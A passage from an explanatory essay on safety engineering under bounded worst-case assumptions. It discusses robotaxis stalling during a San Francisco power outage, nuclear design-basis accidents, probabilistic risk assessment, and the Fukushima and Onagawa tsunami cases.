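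The failure came from a combination of events with a common cause. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once in ten hours and an operator needs a minute to reply. On average, fewer than two operators are busy, so a team of ten can easily keep up. If a power cut makes each car ask once every 50 minutes, 20 requests arrive per minute, and the ten operators' queue grows until the outage ends. (These figures are invented. Waymo declined to tell the city how many operators it has for each car.) A check that makes one car safer can therefore stop a fleet, even when every car behaves as its designers intended. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this may be hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

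The SFCTA, San Francisco's transport authority, reports that at least three stopped Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could do far more harm after an earthquake. If a designer's constraints cover only collisions, a stopped car satisfies them all, even if it endangers a patient by delaying an ambulance.

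The figures for this event are hard to reconcile. The SFCTA reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, while Fortune put the whole San Francisco fleet in the hundreds and said that nobody knew how many were on the road. The authority may have counted stops instead of cars, but it doesn't say so. It also reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Dividing 63 by Waymo's 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because one car may have crossed dozens of signals and many stalled cars later drove on by themselves. Waymo didn't disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

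Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". Cruise had made the opposite change, programming its cars to stay put. Each change makes sense for the event that prompted it, but together they suggest that no single action is a safe default for a car in a city, and that designers have to use the car's information about its surroundings to determine when stopping is safe. Neither case tests the all-outcomes rule, because neither company has said that its cars follow it.

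### Design-basis accidents

Nuclear engineers have drawn up lists of this kind since the 1950s. At first, American regulators asked for the "maximum credible accident", the worst that experts thought could happen. This grew into a set of *design-basis accidents*, which a plant must withstand without releasing more radiation than the law allows.

The standard example is a clean break of the largest cooling pipe, with water escaping from both ends. Under American rules, emergency cooling must then keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 1,204 degrees Celsius. The calculation must also assume that the plant has lost outside power and that one component of the safety system fails, whichever one does the most harm. Plants therefore have at least two separate sets of emergency pumps and generators.

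The second assumption is the *single-failure criterion*, which means planning for one fault in addition to the accident itself. Like planners that tolerate a fixed number of faults, it doesn't guarantee safety if two occur. Regulators also left some accidents off the list. They considered a sudden rupture of the steel vessel around the reactor so unlikely, given careful manufacture and inspection, that no plant has to survive one.

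Like RSS, this method replaces "whatever may happen" with a bounded worst case. This gives engineers definite requirements that they can meet and an inspector can check. But the method does not estimate how probable the listed accidents are, or how much risk remains from accidents that are not listed.

### Estimating the risk outside the list

The first large attempt to find out was the *Reactor Safety Study*, which a team under Norman Rasmussen completed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. The study founded *probabilistic risk assessment*. An *event tree* starts from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* traces the failure of each system back to pumps, valves and human errors whose failure rates engineers can estimate. Multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the probabilities along a branch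 gives the frequency of that branch, and adding up the branches that end in a molten core gives the total frequency of core melt.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor would have one core melt in about 20,000 years of operation. Large pipe breaks, which had dominated the design rules, contributed little to this risk, while small leaks and ordinary disturbances followed by several failures contributed more. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was of the second kind. A relief valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling.

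A review group under Harold Lewis concluded in 1978 that the study had understated the uncertainties in its estimate. Failures with a shared cause are a large part of what makes such estimates difficult. Suppose an initial fault occurs once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails 1 per cent of the time. If the pumps fail independently, both fail after such a fault once in 10 million years. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that something disables both, such as a flood, the combined failure becomes 11 times as frequent.

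Regulators therefore kept the list and used the probabilities to correct it. Risk assessments helped to show that the list omitted *station blackouts*, in which a plant loses both its outside power supply and its emergency generators. Since 1988, American operators have had to show that their plants can survive a blackout for a set time, usually a few hours. But under a 1990 Japanese safety guide, designers did not need to consider a long blackout, because they could expect workers to restore a power line or repair a generator.

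### The tsunami at Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi plant also had a design height for tsunamis, originally set in the 1960s at 3.1 metres above the local reference level. This figure came from the highest water level in a nearby port's records, which went back only a few decades. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later raised it to 5.7 metres and then to 6.1. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

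On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the emergency generators started as planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site to a height of about 14 to 15 metres. It disabled the generators of reactors 1 to 4, much of the switchgear and, at some reactors, the batteries, and three reactor cores melted. The plant had spare equipment in case a single component failed, but most of it stood in low-lying rooms that the same wave could reach.

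The wave was unforeseen in the sense that it was not on the planner's list, but it is far from clear that it was unforeseen in the ordinary sense. In 2002, a Japanese government panel estimated a probability of about 20 per cent that a large tsunami earthquake would occur within 30 years somewhere along the trench off the east coast, and about 6 per cent for any particular stretch. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers ran a trial calculation that placed such an earthquake off Fukushima and obtained a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. The company treated the result as hypothetical and asked a society of civil engineers to study the method further.

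Six per cent in 30 years is about 0.2 per cent a year. Regulators commonly aim for a core melt no more than once in 10,000 years per reactor, which is 0.01 per cent a year. Even if only one such earthquake in twenty had flooded the plant badly enough to melt a core, this cause alone would have reached that limit. The estimate was uncertain because it was based on three historical earthquakes in 400 years. Engineers can still include an uncertain 0.2 per cent when they add up probabilities, but when they set a design height, they must either accept the scenario in full or ignore it.

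Japanese institutions have disagreed ever since about whether the disaster was foreseeable. In 2012, a parliamentary commission of inquiry wrote that it "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". A Tokyo court agreed in 2022 and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. In 2025, the city's high court overturned that judgement because it didn't think the evidence before 2011 had been strong enough to oblige the executives to act.

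The nearby Onagawa plant stood closer to the epicentre and faced a wave of about 13 metres. Its first design estimate had also been only about 3 metres, but the company had built the plant at 14.8 metres, which no regulator had required, and the reactors shut down safely. The comparison shows that a margin beyond the official list can matter more than the list's accuracy, though one pair of plants can't establish how well design heights work in general.

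Since then, regulators have raised the design heights and prepared for accidents without specifying their causes. In 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to keep portable pumps and generators, protected from floods and earthquakes, for use if the installed ones fail for any reason. The order starts from a dangerous state, a reactor without power or cooling, and requires a way out of it, as Tumato does for the factory robot.
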